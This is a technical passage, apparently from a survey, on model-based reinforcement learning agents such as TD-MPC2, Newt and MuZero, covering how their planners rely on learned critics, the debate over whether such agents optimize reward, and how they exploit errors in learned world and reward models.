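The first TD-MPC needed different settings for different tasks, and its training sometimes became unstable. TD-MPC2 uses the same settings for all tasks. It shortens the horizon to three steps, which in the DeepMind Control Suite covers six of an episode's 1,000 simulator steps. Each decision requires fewer than 10,000 predicted rewards, compared with about 120,000 for PlaNet. The critic has to estimate the reward from the other 994 steps, and if rewards are steady, its estimate makes up about 97% of a plan's score at the discount factor of 0.99 used for the suite.

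The instability arose because TD-MPC did not limit the values in its latent state. The gradients could grow until learning failed, even on easy tasks such as standing. TD-MPC2 divides the latent state into groups of eight numbers and rescales each group so that its numbers are positive and add to 1. Hansen and colleagues call this SimNorm and consider it essential for stable training.

The scale of rewards was another problem, because with squared errors a task with rewards in the hundreds produces far larger updates than one with rewards below 1. Like Dreamer version 3, TD-MPC2 instead predicts probabilities over a set of possible values for both rewards and returns. It uses 101 values on a logarithmic scale. The size of the reward and return losses then no longer depends on the size of the rewards, which matters most when one network learns many tasks. To counteract overestimation, the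 agent also trains five critics and uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen ones as the target. Its actor now samples actions from a probability distribution and receives an entropy bonus.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks from four collections, including robot arms, walking robots and a simulated hand with muscles. It did better overall than SAC, DreamerV3 and the original TD-MPC on each collection, even though SAC and TD-MPC had settings tuned to the task. In the hardest manipulation task, a robot arm had to pick up any of 74 objects. TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other agents failed to learn the task with the same amount of data.

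The results of comparing TD-MPC2 with Dreamer depend partly on who ran the tests. The *Nature* article on Dreamer version 3 reported that the two agents were level on control from joint data and that Dreamer was ahead on control from images. The TD-MPC2 paper found them comparable on ten image tasks. In that paper, TD-MPC2's clearest wins over Dreamer were in difficult locomotion and fine manipulation, with three training runs per task. TD-MPC2 could not play Atari or Minecraft because its planner needs continuous actions.

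### One agent for many tasks

Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once. These agents learned entirely from 545 million recorded steps, which 240 single-task agents had collected during their own training. The score is an average over tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Weights | GPU days | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 | 57.1 |
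| 48 million | 12 | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 | 70.6 |

The researchers see no sign that performance has levelled off. This is hard to reconcile with the last row, where increasing the number of weights more than sixfold raised the score by only 2.6 points.

A task embedding, a list of 96 learned numbers, identifies the agent's task. All five networks take it as input, so the same latent state and action can have a high predicted reward in one task and a low one in another. Switching the embedding makes the planner optimize a different predicted reward with the same weights.

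*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), extends this to an agent called Newt, which learns 200 tasks at once by interacting with all of them. Newt replaces the task embedding with a written instruction, such as "Run backward quickly", which a pretrained language network converts into numbers. Its average score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.438 with instructions and 0.371 without them. On the training tasks, instructions worked about as well as TD-MPC2's task embeddings, but they can also describe tasks that the agent has never seen.

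Newt can perform better when an instruction uses a familiar but wrong word for an object than when it uses the correct one. In pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the object correctly and 21.0% of the time when the instruction called it a cube, a word from training. The effect was reversed in pick-and-place tasks, where Newt succeeded 10.5% of the time with the correct name and 0% with "cube". A planner that depends on predicted reward and value needs both networks to process the instruction correctly, and two hundred fixed instructions were apparently too few to train them to do so.

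Newt scored higher overall than TD-MPC2 and two model-free agents, PPO and FastTD3, when each had 100 million steps of experience. But Newt also had 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, recorded by single-task TD-MPC2 agents that had trained for a billion steps in total. The TD-MPC2 agent in the comparison had neither demonstrations nor instructions. On Atari and two other task collections, Newt often did about as well as an agent that only imitated the demonstrations.

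*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Newt's 200 tasks for its experiments, and *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) extends them into a dataset of 427 hours of video with recorded actions and rewards. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

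### Acting by search or by the actor alone

TD-MPC has both a planner and an actor, so a trained agent can run without search, with the actor choosing every action. Hansen and colleagues tested this on fully trained agents from the first version, and the actor generally did worse than the planner. The gap tended to be larger for robots with many motors, such as a four-legged robot with twelve. On cartpole tasks, the amount of planning made relatively little difference.

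More search generally improved performance on the four-legged robot, but only up to a point. Running fewer rounds of planning could halve the computation without reducing performance.

The comparison measures what search adds when a trained agent acts, but not how good the actor would have been if trained without a planner. The actor learned from experience the planner collected, so it had already benefited from the search.

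Newt trains on the demonstrations before it interacts with any environment, and its actor learns to imitate them. Hansen and colleagues found that this actor performed better than the planner at the start of reinforcement learning, because the planner relies on the critic to score plans and the critic was still comparatively inaccurate. Newt therefore keeps its plans close to the actor's choices at first and removes this constraint over the first 12% of training.

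Newt also adds a term to the actor's training objective. The actor still learns to choose actions with high $Q$, but the new term trains it to match recorded actions, most of which came from the planner or from demonstrations by other planners. The actor, which can act without searching, thus learns from the results of earlier searches.

Newt's world model can be used to plan beyond the short horizon. Hansen and colleagues used it to plan up to 48 steps ahead, 16 times its training horizon, and executed the whole plan without new observations from the environment. In most of the eight tasks they tried, this worked nearly as well as replanning at every step. The failures included a walking robot whose predicted movements drifted from the real ones, and an Atari game with random events that the model could not predict.

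In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues drop the search because they consider sampling action sequences inefficient. They first train a world model on many tasks, then train a policy by passing gradients through the model, much as Dreamer version 1 does. They argue that a well-regularized model can respond more smoothly to changes in actions than the real dynamics do, which makes the gradients more useful.

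Users can turn TD-MPC's search on or off after training, which determines whether the agent maximizes predicted return when it acts. With the search on, the agent compares hundreds of plans by their predicted rewards and the critic's value estimates. With it off, the actor picks an action without computing a reward or a value, as Dreamer's actor does. On a simple task, the two modes might be hard to tell apart from the agent's behavior.

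## The dispute over planners that rely on a learned value function

When TD-MPC plans, most of the score it maximizes comes from its critic. Turner disagrees with two other writers on AI, Gwern and Steven Byrnes, about whether an agent like this optimizes reward. Their main example is AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by using a neural network to help search through possible moves.

### How AlphaZero searches

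AlphaZero is given the rules of its games, so it can compute exactly which position follows from any move. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the policy prior. The network also serves as a critic by estimating the game's result. Before each move, AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search averages the estimate into the values of all the moves that led there.

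Jinke He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for choosing moves within a simulation. They describe it for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which inherited most of the search. At each position $s$, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate for the move so far, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy prior, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, and $c$ grows very slowly with the total count. The second term favours moves that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried. While a move remains untried, the numerator keeps growing and the denominator stays at 1, so a long enough search will try every move with nonzero prior probability. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses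 the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

Turner's March 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* again criticized the idea that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward. In the comments, Gwern complained that Turner treated planners as "annoying exceptions". Turner answered that reward is not the optimization target in AlphaZero either.

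Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its "optimization power" comes from explicit search on an explicit reward, as in AIXI. But AlphaZero's search relies mostly on the outputs of a network. That network was trained on reward, but Turner doesn't think this makes its output a measure of reward. The network may have learned to respond to something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger". He argues that using the search and the network to improve each other does not make the whole system directly optimize reward. He also points out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without the search.

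Gwern's reply has three premises:

1. With enough simulations, the search tree becomes the complete game tree, with the true result at the end of every branch. Any errors in the network's estimates then wash out.
2. The network therefore only saves time. It is a cache, meaning a store of answers that the search would otherwise have to compute, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change which function it is.
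3. The network's estimates come from reward in the first place, and further search and training correct them.

As evidence, Gwern points to Go and chess programs that use this kind of search. When they are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take big risks. They do this because the tree passes back only wins and losses, not the margin of victory.

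This is good evidence against the suggestion that such programs pursue captured pieces. It doesn't show whether they pursue reward or winning, because in these games winning produces the reward. To separate the two, suppose someone changed AlphaZero's code to count a lost game as a win, but left the network unchanged. Near the end of a game, the simulations would reach final positions, and AlphaZero would immediately start playing to lose. In the opening, hardly any simulations would reach the end, so AlphaZero would follow its old estimates and play to win. More simulations would make it switch earlier in the game, but no computer could search the whole tree of Go from the first move.

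So the first premise is true only in a limit that AlphaZero never approaches in the opening. In practice, Gwern's conclusion depends on the third premise, that training brings the network's estimates into line with reward.

### Byrnes on what the agent plans towards

Byrnes agrees that such agents plan, but questions whether they plan to maximize reward. An agent imagining a possible future usually cannot look up the environment reward, so it consults a learned value function. He concludes that the agent is then trying to maximize the learned value, which may differ from the reward. In his view, AlphaZero does this except when the game is about to end.

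He expects the same of artificial general intelligence if people build it with model-based reinforcement learning. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, which announces his fifteen-part series, likewise compares such systems to agents with an actor, a critic and a world model. His example is a system that has a vague idea for a new kind of microscope. He cannot imagine how anyone would write an external reward function to score such an idea, but he can easily see how a learned value function could score it.

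Byrnes also considers the reply that the value function will approach the true reward function with enough training. He says this depends on the algorithm and the environment, and he doubts it will happen in a world that keeps changing, where there are too many actions to try and some are irreversible. His argument is similar to Turner's objection to convergence theorems, but it concerns the value function rather than the policy.

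PlaNet's search uses a learned reward model, which is neither the external reward function nor the learned value function that Byrnes contrasts. Like a critic, the model can score imagined states and can be wrong. But it predicts the reward of a single step, so the correct prediction doesn't depend on how the agent will behave later. Byrnes's argument still applies to PlaNet, which plans towards a learned quantity, but in a weaker form because that quantity directly estimates the reward.

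### Direct and amortized optimization

Another commenter, Beren, suggested describing the disagreement with terms he had introduced in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written as part of work at the company Conjecture. A direct optimizer computes its answer anew in each situation, as a chess program does when it searches through moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function that maps situations to answers. Training this function takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the computation used for training is spread over many uses.

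Beren holds that direct optimizers do target reward. Amortized agents, such as those trained by policy gradients or Q-learning, repeat and generalize the behaviour that led to reward in training. He argues that even with unlimited computing power, an amortized optimizer would find only the best prediction of a solution that its training data supports, whereas a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways completely unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized one depends on how well its network generalizes.

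He pairs direct optimization with model-based agents and amortized optimization with model-free ones, though he notes that most modern planners combine them. The pairing fits PlaNet, which searches before every action, but not Dreamer, whose actor is purely amortized even though it is trained with a model. A comment under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* calls Dreamer version 3 clearly a step towards maximizing utility. That may be true of its training, but its actor doesn't compare outcomes when it acts.

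TD-MPC is a hybrid of the kind Beren describes, and its planning horizon $H$ determines how much the score it maximizes depends on the critic. With $H = 0$, the score would be just $Q(z,a)$, as in Q-learning, which Beren counts as amortized. As $H$ grows, the critic's discounted estimate counts for less and the score approaches the sum of predicted rewards alone.

Turner told Beren that he would call a model-based agent "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimization is direct. AIXI fails the first condition because nobody can run it, and he considers even its computable variant a bad use of computation. He added that direct optimization had not worked at scale. PlaNet probably meets both conditions on its six tasks, though those tasks are small and it optimizes predicted reward rather than actual reward. Whether TD-MPC meets them depends on how one measures direct optimization.

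### More search in a learned model

Gwern's first premise depends on the fact that AlphaZero knows the rules and that its search can reach the end of the game, where it receives the true result. PlaNet and TD-MPC instead predict the next state with a learned model, and their searches never receive a reward from the environment, however deep they go.

If PlaNet tried a billion action sequences instead of 10,000, it would at best find the one with the highest reward predicted by its model. If the model wrongly predicts reward in the repainted dead end, a more thorough search will find the dead end more reliably. PlaNet might not even find the model's optimum, because the guarantee for tree search doesn't extend to methods that repeatedly fit a Gaussian to the best samples. These methods can settle near a mediocre plan, as in the invented example where refitting moved the planner away from the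 reward of 10.

For TD-MPC, trying more action sequences also does not correct the critic's errors, because the search still stops after $H$ steps. A longer horizon would reduce the critic's influence but rely more on the learned dynamics, whose errors tend to build up.

Gwern's second premise fits AlphaZero and MuZero better than TD-MPC. MuZero trains its policy to match the moves its search preferred and trains its value estimates partly on values the search computed, so both store results of earlier searches. TD-MPC's critic does not store search results, because it estimates the actor's performance, not the planner's. Newt's actor is closer to a cache because it learns to imitate the planner.

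The third premise is that training corrects the estimates. New experience can correct a reward model or a critic, but only in the places the agent visits. Suppose an agent can turn left, for a true return of 10, or right, for a true return of 3. Its critic estimates 2 for left and 5 for right. The agent goes right, receives 3 and lowers that estimate to 3. Because 3 is still higher than 2, it keeps going right and never learns about the 10 unless it explores. Training therefore tends to correct overestimates, since the agent acts on them, but underestimates can persist because the agent avoids the actions they apply to.

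Byrnes's irreversible actions are an exception to the first half of that rule. A robot that overestimates the value of rolling down a staircase will get accurate data by doing it, but may then be unable to use that data. PlaNet and TD-MPC control simulated robots that reset after every episode and whose physics stays the same. These conditions make Gwern's third premise more likely to hold, so good results on such tasks are weak evidence about the world Byrnes has in mind.

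### How much of a plan's score is predicted reward?

One way to measure the direct part is to ask how much of a plan's score comes from predicted rewards and how much from the critic. Suppose that every step pays a reward of 1 forever, the reward model is accurate and the critic is exact. In TD-MPC, the predicted rewards then contribute

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t = \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

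out of a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a share of $1-\gamma^H$. Dreamer's λ-return, which serves only as a training target, mixes in the critic at every step, so each predicted reward carries an extra factor of λ for every step before it. The predicted rewards contribute $\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(\gamma\lambda)^k$ to the same total.

| Agent | Settings | From predicted rewards | From the critic | Share of predicted rewards |
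|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | $H=12$, no discount | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| TD-MPC | $H=5$, $\gamma=0.99$ | 4.9 | 95.1 | 4.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | $H=3$, $\gamma=0.99$ | 3.0 | 97.0 | 3.0% |
| Dreamer version 3 | $H=15$, $\gamma=0.997$, $\lambda=0.95$ | 10.5 | 322.8 | 3.2% |

The first 15 rewards make up 4% of the full return. Dreamer's share is slightly lower because the λ-return replaces part of those rewards with the critic's estimates.

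By this measure, TD-MPC seems to search mostly for plans that the critic values highly, with predicted reward adding a little. At a discount factor of 0.99, the planner would have to look about 230 steps ahead to bring the critic's share down to 10%. With a 48-step plan, the longest that Hansen and colleagues tried with Newt, the critic's share would still be 62%.

But these shares can be misleading, because a planner chooses between plans and only the differences between their scores matter. Here are three invented plans for TD-MPC2:

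| Plan | Predicted rewards | Critic's estimate after step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 100.0 |
| E | 0, 1, 1 | 100 | 99.0 |
| F | 1, 1, 1 | 90 | 90.3 |

The critic provides 97% of D's score, but D scores higher than E entirely because of the reward model. The choice between D and F depends only on the critic.

The shares also depend on where the designers put zero on the reward scale. If they subtracted 1 from every reward and the networks learned the new values, every score would fall by 100. D's score would be 0, so its percentages would be meaningless, but the planner would rank the plans as before. The weights that TD-MPC gives its best plans would stay the same too, since $e^{\tau\phi}$ would shrink by the same factor for each of them. (This assumes that no plan ends the episode early. Otherwise a constant reward would matter, because an agent that survives longer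 collects more of it.)

A better way to measure this would be to rank the plans that TD-MPC actually considers, once by predicted rewards alone and once by the critic alone, and compare how often each ranking agrees with the final choice. The answer would vary by task. When a robot arm is about to touch its target, predicted rewards may determine the choice. For a walking robot, the critic probably matters more, since a stumble may reduce reward only slightly in the next three steps but a great deal afterwards.

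### What search contributes to MuZero

Another approach is to remove the search and see how much worse the agent does. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues did this with MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero searches as AlphaZero does, but in a latent state with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and moves. It resembles TD-MPC in this respect and in having no network for reconstructing images.

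The experiments covered eight tasks, including Atari games, Go on a small board, simulated robots and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. MuZero can use its search to compute training targets, to choose actions while it collects experience, and to choose actions in the final test. The researchers trained versions that used it for only some of these purposes. On the scale below, 0 is the score of an untrained policy and 100 is that of full MuZero:

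| Training targets | Collecting experience | Final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of lookahead | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7 |
| Search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5 |
| One step of lookahead | Search | Policy prior | 66.7 |
| Search | Search | Policy prior | 90.3 |
| Search | Search | Search | 100 |

A MuZero agent trained with search kept about 90% of its performance without search in the final test, which fits Turner's remark about AlphaZero. Searching during the test made a small difference on most tasks, though it was crucial in Go and in acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. But an agent trained with only one step of lookahead scored about half as much, so much of the policy prior's skill came from earlier searches, as Gwern's description of the network as a cache suggests.

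Search therefore contributes about 10 points out of 100 to MuZero's optimization if we count only the final test, and about 53 if we also count training. Turner's criterion doesn't specify which to count. The smaller figure seems more relevant to what a trained agent maximizes when it acts. But it underestimates the role of search on unfamiliar problems, since search has little to improve when the policy prior already favors the right move.

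Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether more search helps a trained agent, which bears on Gwern's first premise. On the seven tasks other than Go, they trained agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move, then let them use up to 625. The median score fell 4.7 points below that of normal MuZero, possibly because errors in the learned model build up. When they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, extra search raised the median by only about 2 points. MuZero's developers had found that more search helped in Go.

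Performance collapsed when the agent switched to breadth-first search, which examines every possible move at each depth regardless of the policy prior. This happened even when the agent used the true simulator and the value function was the only learned part still in use. Sokoban, for example, has five possible moves, so a search with five simulations tries each once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy prior. Breadth-first search probably fails because the value function is least accurate for moves the agent rarely makes, and a search that considers all of them tends to pick one whose value the function overestimates.

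Even with a perfect model, therefore, the critic's errors still mattered at every amount of search the researchers tried. This doesn't refute Gwern's claim, which is about unlimited search, but behavior in that limit doesn't predict what these agents do. The result supports Byrnes for agents that have to plan with limited search.

TD-MPC works well on many tasks, even though its planner samples most of its plans without using the actor, which might expose it to the same problem. One probable reason is that TD-MPC searches this way throughout training, whereas MuZero was used with breadth-first search only after training had finished. When TD-MPC's planner picks an action whose value it overestimates, the agent carries out the action and observes the actual reward.

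### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

Jinke He and colleagues examined MuZero's learned model separately from its value function. They trained 80 agents across three tasks with no randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the model's predicted sum of discounted rewards with the actual sum.

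The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps but got worse over longer sequences, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. In every task, the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, and this was clear in the first two tasks. This is a problem for planning, because a search is meant to find something better than the agent's current behaviour. If the model doesn't predict that a better policy is better, a longer search won't reveal it.

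The researchers then had agents plan with random play inside the learned model instead of value estimates. In some runs they also removed the policy prior, so the search began with no preference among moves. Without the prior, planning worked to some extent for the pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did modestly better than the prior alone for the pole and the spacecraft, but no better in Breakout.

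In AlphaZero the prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves, and in MuZero it also keeps the search among moves that the model can predict. MuZero's choice of move is therefore a compromise between high predicted return and staying close to its earlier policy. The penalty that keeps Dreamer 4's policy near human play has a somewhat similar effect. Without this restraint, the search would find moves with higher predicted return, but the agent would get less reward from the environment.

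PlaNet seems to contradict this. It searches without a policy prior, yet on its six original tasks it did nearly as well searching in a learned model as in the true simulator. One likely reason is that the same search collects the model's training data. PlaNet's model also learns to predict images, and He and colleagues suggest that predicting observations may help a model generalize when data is scarce. The evidence is mixed. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct observations, its model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much as before.

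## When the learned reward model or world model is wrong

An agent that maximizes predicted reward will sometimes choose a plan because the model overestimates its reward. Researchers call this model exploitation. It can happen even if the model's errors average out to zero, because choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward favors plans whose reward is overestimated.

### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

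Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all earn the same return. Its model scores each plan with an independent Gaussian error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the plan with the highest score will earn about 3.2 less than predicted. With 10 plans the expected shortfall is 1.5, and with 10,000 it is 3.9. (Similar plans tend to share errors, so a real planner has fewer independent chances to be wrong than it has plans.)

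In practice, plans also differ in their true value. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 as well, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 above the average plan. Half of that, about 2.3, is real improvement over a random plan, so the search is still worthwhile, but the other half is error.

The worse problem is that a model's errors are larger where it has little data. Suppose 900 plans are familiar, with a typical error of 0.5, and 100 are unfamiliar, with a typical error of 2. If all the plans have the same true value, the highest-scoring familiar plan will score about 1.6 too high and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one about 5 too high. The planner will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan, even though only a tenth of the plans are unfamiliar.

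Dreamer's actor has the same problem, though it never compares 1,000 plans at once. Each update moves it towards actions with a higher predicted return, whether the prediction is high because the action is good or because the model is wrong. Over many updates in imagination, the actor can learn to reach states where the model predicts too high a return. Dreamer version 1 passes gradients through the model, an approach that the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as efficient but more vulnerable to model errors. One reason may be that a reward model can predict every recorded reward well and still have the wrong slope between the recorded points.

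*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a learned model as exploitable if some policy earns more reward than another in the real environment but less in the model. The main theorem covers finite environments and any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy. On such a set, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same value. This remains true if we consider only policies that are close to optimal.

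The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. It also assumes that the reward function is correct and only the predicted transitions are wrong. When the reward model is wrong, Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards applies directly, with the reward model as the proxy and the environment reward as the true reward. The same theorem implies their result that almost any proxy is hackable on a large set of policies.

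### What acting in the environment corrects

Acting in the environment tends to correct a model's overestimates but not its underestimates. Exploitation can therefore direct data collection to the places where the model's estimates are too high.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, train robot policies from scratch in a world model based on Dreamer 4's design, with no penalty for departing from human behaviour. They deliberately let reinforcement learning find policies that earn artificially high returns by exploiting the world model or the reward model, then run those policies on the real robot and finetune the models on the recordings. For a humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its handle, seven rounds of this targeted collection supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data.

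An agent that learns only from fixed recordings, like Dreamer 4, can't correct its model by collecting new data, so the choice of recordings matters more. Human demonstrations mostly show successes, and *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that video models trained on them often predict success when the robot would fail. The researchers instead collected data by letting a robot attempt varied tasks by itself for up to eight hours at a time. With six hours of data each, the model trained on this play predicted missed grasps more accurately than the one trained on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning inside the play-trained model improved success rates on the real robot by up to 65%.

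### DreamSmooth: rewards the model leaves out

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2024) found that Dreamer version 3 often failed on tasks with sparse rewards because its reward model predicted no reward where there was one.

In one version of RoboDesk, a robot arm has to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. The environment gives up to about 10 reward per step for progress and 300 for completing each task. Dreamer learned the first task and then got stuck. Its reward model did not reliably predict the 300 for completing the second. In a simulated earthmoving task, the reward model failed to predict the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped them beside it. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the model failed to predict rewards from most of the 24 sources.

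Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to timing. The reward of 300 arrives on the single step when the block first touches the bin, and even a person could not identify that step from the camera images. If the model predicts 300 one step too early, it makes an error of 300 on each of two steps. If it predicts 0 throughout, it makes only one such error. Missing the reward entirely therefore gives half the total squared error of predicting it one step early.

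This doesn't fully explain why the reward disappears. If a reward of 300 is equally likely to fall on any of three steps, predicting 100 on each minimizes the squared error and preserves the total. But Lee and colleagues followed Dreamer in training on the logarithm of the reward, and minimizing the squared error on that scale gives a prediction of only about 5.7 per step. With an absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which is 0. That would fit their finding that an absolute error made performance on RoboDesk much worse.

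One remedy is to smooth the recorded rewards over time before training the reward model. A reward of 300 spread evenly over nine steps becomes 33.3 per step. Predicting the smoothed reward one step late then gives a total squared error of about 2,200, while missing it entirely gives 10,000. Smoothing keeps the total reward the same and takes one line of code.

With smoothing, the reward models predicted most of the sparse rewards, and Dreamer learned faster and completed more tasks in RoboDesk, earthmoving and a task where a robot hand turns a block. Enlarging the reward model instead, from four layers of 768 units to six of 1,280, made almost no difference. Training it on sequences with sparse rewards half the time helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. Each experiment used only three training runs.

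In the RoboDesk result, the environment's reward for the second task was 300, but the agent did not pursue it because its actor learned from a reward model that predicted almost no reward there. REINFORCE would not have this problem because it adds up the rewards the agent receives, and the 300 counts in full whichever step it arrives on. Lee and colleagues used a version of Dreamer that trained its critic only on predicted rewards. The later version described in *Nature* also trains its critic on recorded rewards, which may reduce the problem.

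Smoothing also helped TD-MPC, which consistently managed the robot hand's first rotation only with smoothing. This is weaker evidence about the reward model, because TD-MPC's critic learns from recorded rewards, so smoothing also changed the critic's targets.

In Crafter, Gaussian smoothing improved the detection of rewards for 15 of 19 achievements, yet the agent scored lower than without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives are the cause. Gaussian smoothing spreads a reward backwards as well as forwards in time, so the model has to predict part of it before the agent has earned it, and may then do so when the agent isn't going to earn it at all. Their measure of accuracy counts the rewards the model detects but not its false positives. Both kinds of error affect an agent that maximizes the model's output, because it ignores rewards the model misses and seeks out rewards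 the model wrongly predicts.

### Better predictions do not guarantee better control

Crafter is an example of a more general problem that Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call objective mismatch. Training makes the model's predictions as accurate as possible, in the hope that the planner will then earn more reward. To test this, they trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running half-cheetah. They measured how well each model predicted the next state in three kinds of recorded data, and how much reward a planner earned with it. The correlations between accuracy and reward were:

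| Data used to measure accuracy | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The agent's own experience | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

If accuracy determined performance, these would all be close to 1. One reason they are not is that accuracy is an average over the data, while a planner may depend on a few critical predictions. To show how much accuracy and performance can diverge, Lambert and colleagues started with a cartpole model with which the planner achieved a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. The planner's reward fell to 98, while the model's accuracy on its validation data improved slightly.

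The experiment shows that accuracy on recorded data can't rule out such a model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because these changes were chosen to do harm.

The effect of model errors can also depend on whether the agent collects its own data. Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting images correlated more strongly with a planner's score than accuracy in predicting rewards did, which seems odd because the planner uses only the rewards. They attribute this to exploration. When they trained all their models on the same recordings, the more accurate ones usually did better. But these were often not the models that did best when each agent had to collect its own data, since an inaccurate model can lead an agent somewhere useful by accident.

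One response is to train the model to be accurate where errors matter most. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped on cartpole when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) studies methods that instead compare the critic's value for the predicted next state with its value for the real one. This loss penalizes the model heavily for mistaking a ledge for solid ground, but not for mistaking one cloud for another. However, if the critic wrongly gives the ledge and the ground the same value, the loss doesn't train the model to tell them apart. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that MuZero's way of learning values is biased in stochastic environments, even if its model is perfect.

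### Overestimated values in TD-MPC

In TD-MPC2, the critic supplies most of a plan's score. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimates with the returns from 100 episodes in which the actor controlled the robot. The critic overestimated the return by 15% for a standing hopper and by 231% for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, the overestimates were 746% when it had to slide and 2,159% when it had to run, which means that the critic predicted about 226 for every 10 the actor earned while running.

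These errors persisted during training, even though the agent kept collecting data, because the planner controls the robot while the critic evaluates the actor. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of a long stride that would make the robot fall. The actor learns to choose this stride because it is trained only to maximize the critic's estimate. The planner also simulates the next three steps, where the predicted rewards drop as the robot starts to fall, so it chooses a different action. The robot never takes the stride, so the data contains no fall to correct the overestimate, which spreads to earlier states through the critic's targets.

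Lin and colleagues make the same point with a six-state graph. A planner that looks one step ahead takes the best route from the left and never visits an overvalued end state. When it later starts from the right, it goes to that state because the value was never corrected. An agent that simply followed its critic would have gone there earlier and discovered the error.

Planning does little to protect against these errors. By the paper's analysis, looking $H$ steps ahead multiplies the influence of the critic's errors by at most $\gamma^{H-1}$, compared with following the critic directly. For TD-MPC2, with $H=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. TD-MPC2 can still do well on dog tasks because an error shared by every plan doesn't change how the plans rank.

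To fix the problem, Lin and colleagues kept the planner unchanged and added a term to the actor's training objective that rewards the actor for choosing actions the planner has taken. The critic then evaluates actions for which it has data. The overestimates shrank considerably on all four tasks. Across 14 humanoid tasks, the average return was more than double TD-MPC2's, though on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite it was only slightly higher. TD-MPC2's humanoid made exaggerated movements, whereas the new agent moved cautiously.

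An actor that only imitated the planner and did not use the critic did nearly as well on the two tasks tested. So the gain seems to come mostly from keeping the actor near the data, and hardly at all from better maximizing the critic's estimate.

A critic that accurately estimates the actor's returns still underestimates those of a stronger planner, and according to *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), this makes planning worse. But the planner's data also helps the critic learn about good actions, though not about the actor's bad ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner gave almost the same value to every episode of a much stronger policy. That value was far too low, apparently because the agent's training data contained no actions that good. Training with the planner partly corrected this.

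### What the remedies do to the objective

Most remedies for model exploitation change what the agent maximizes.

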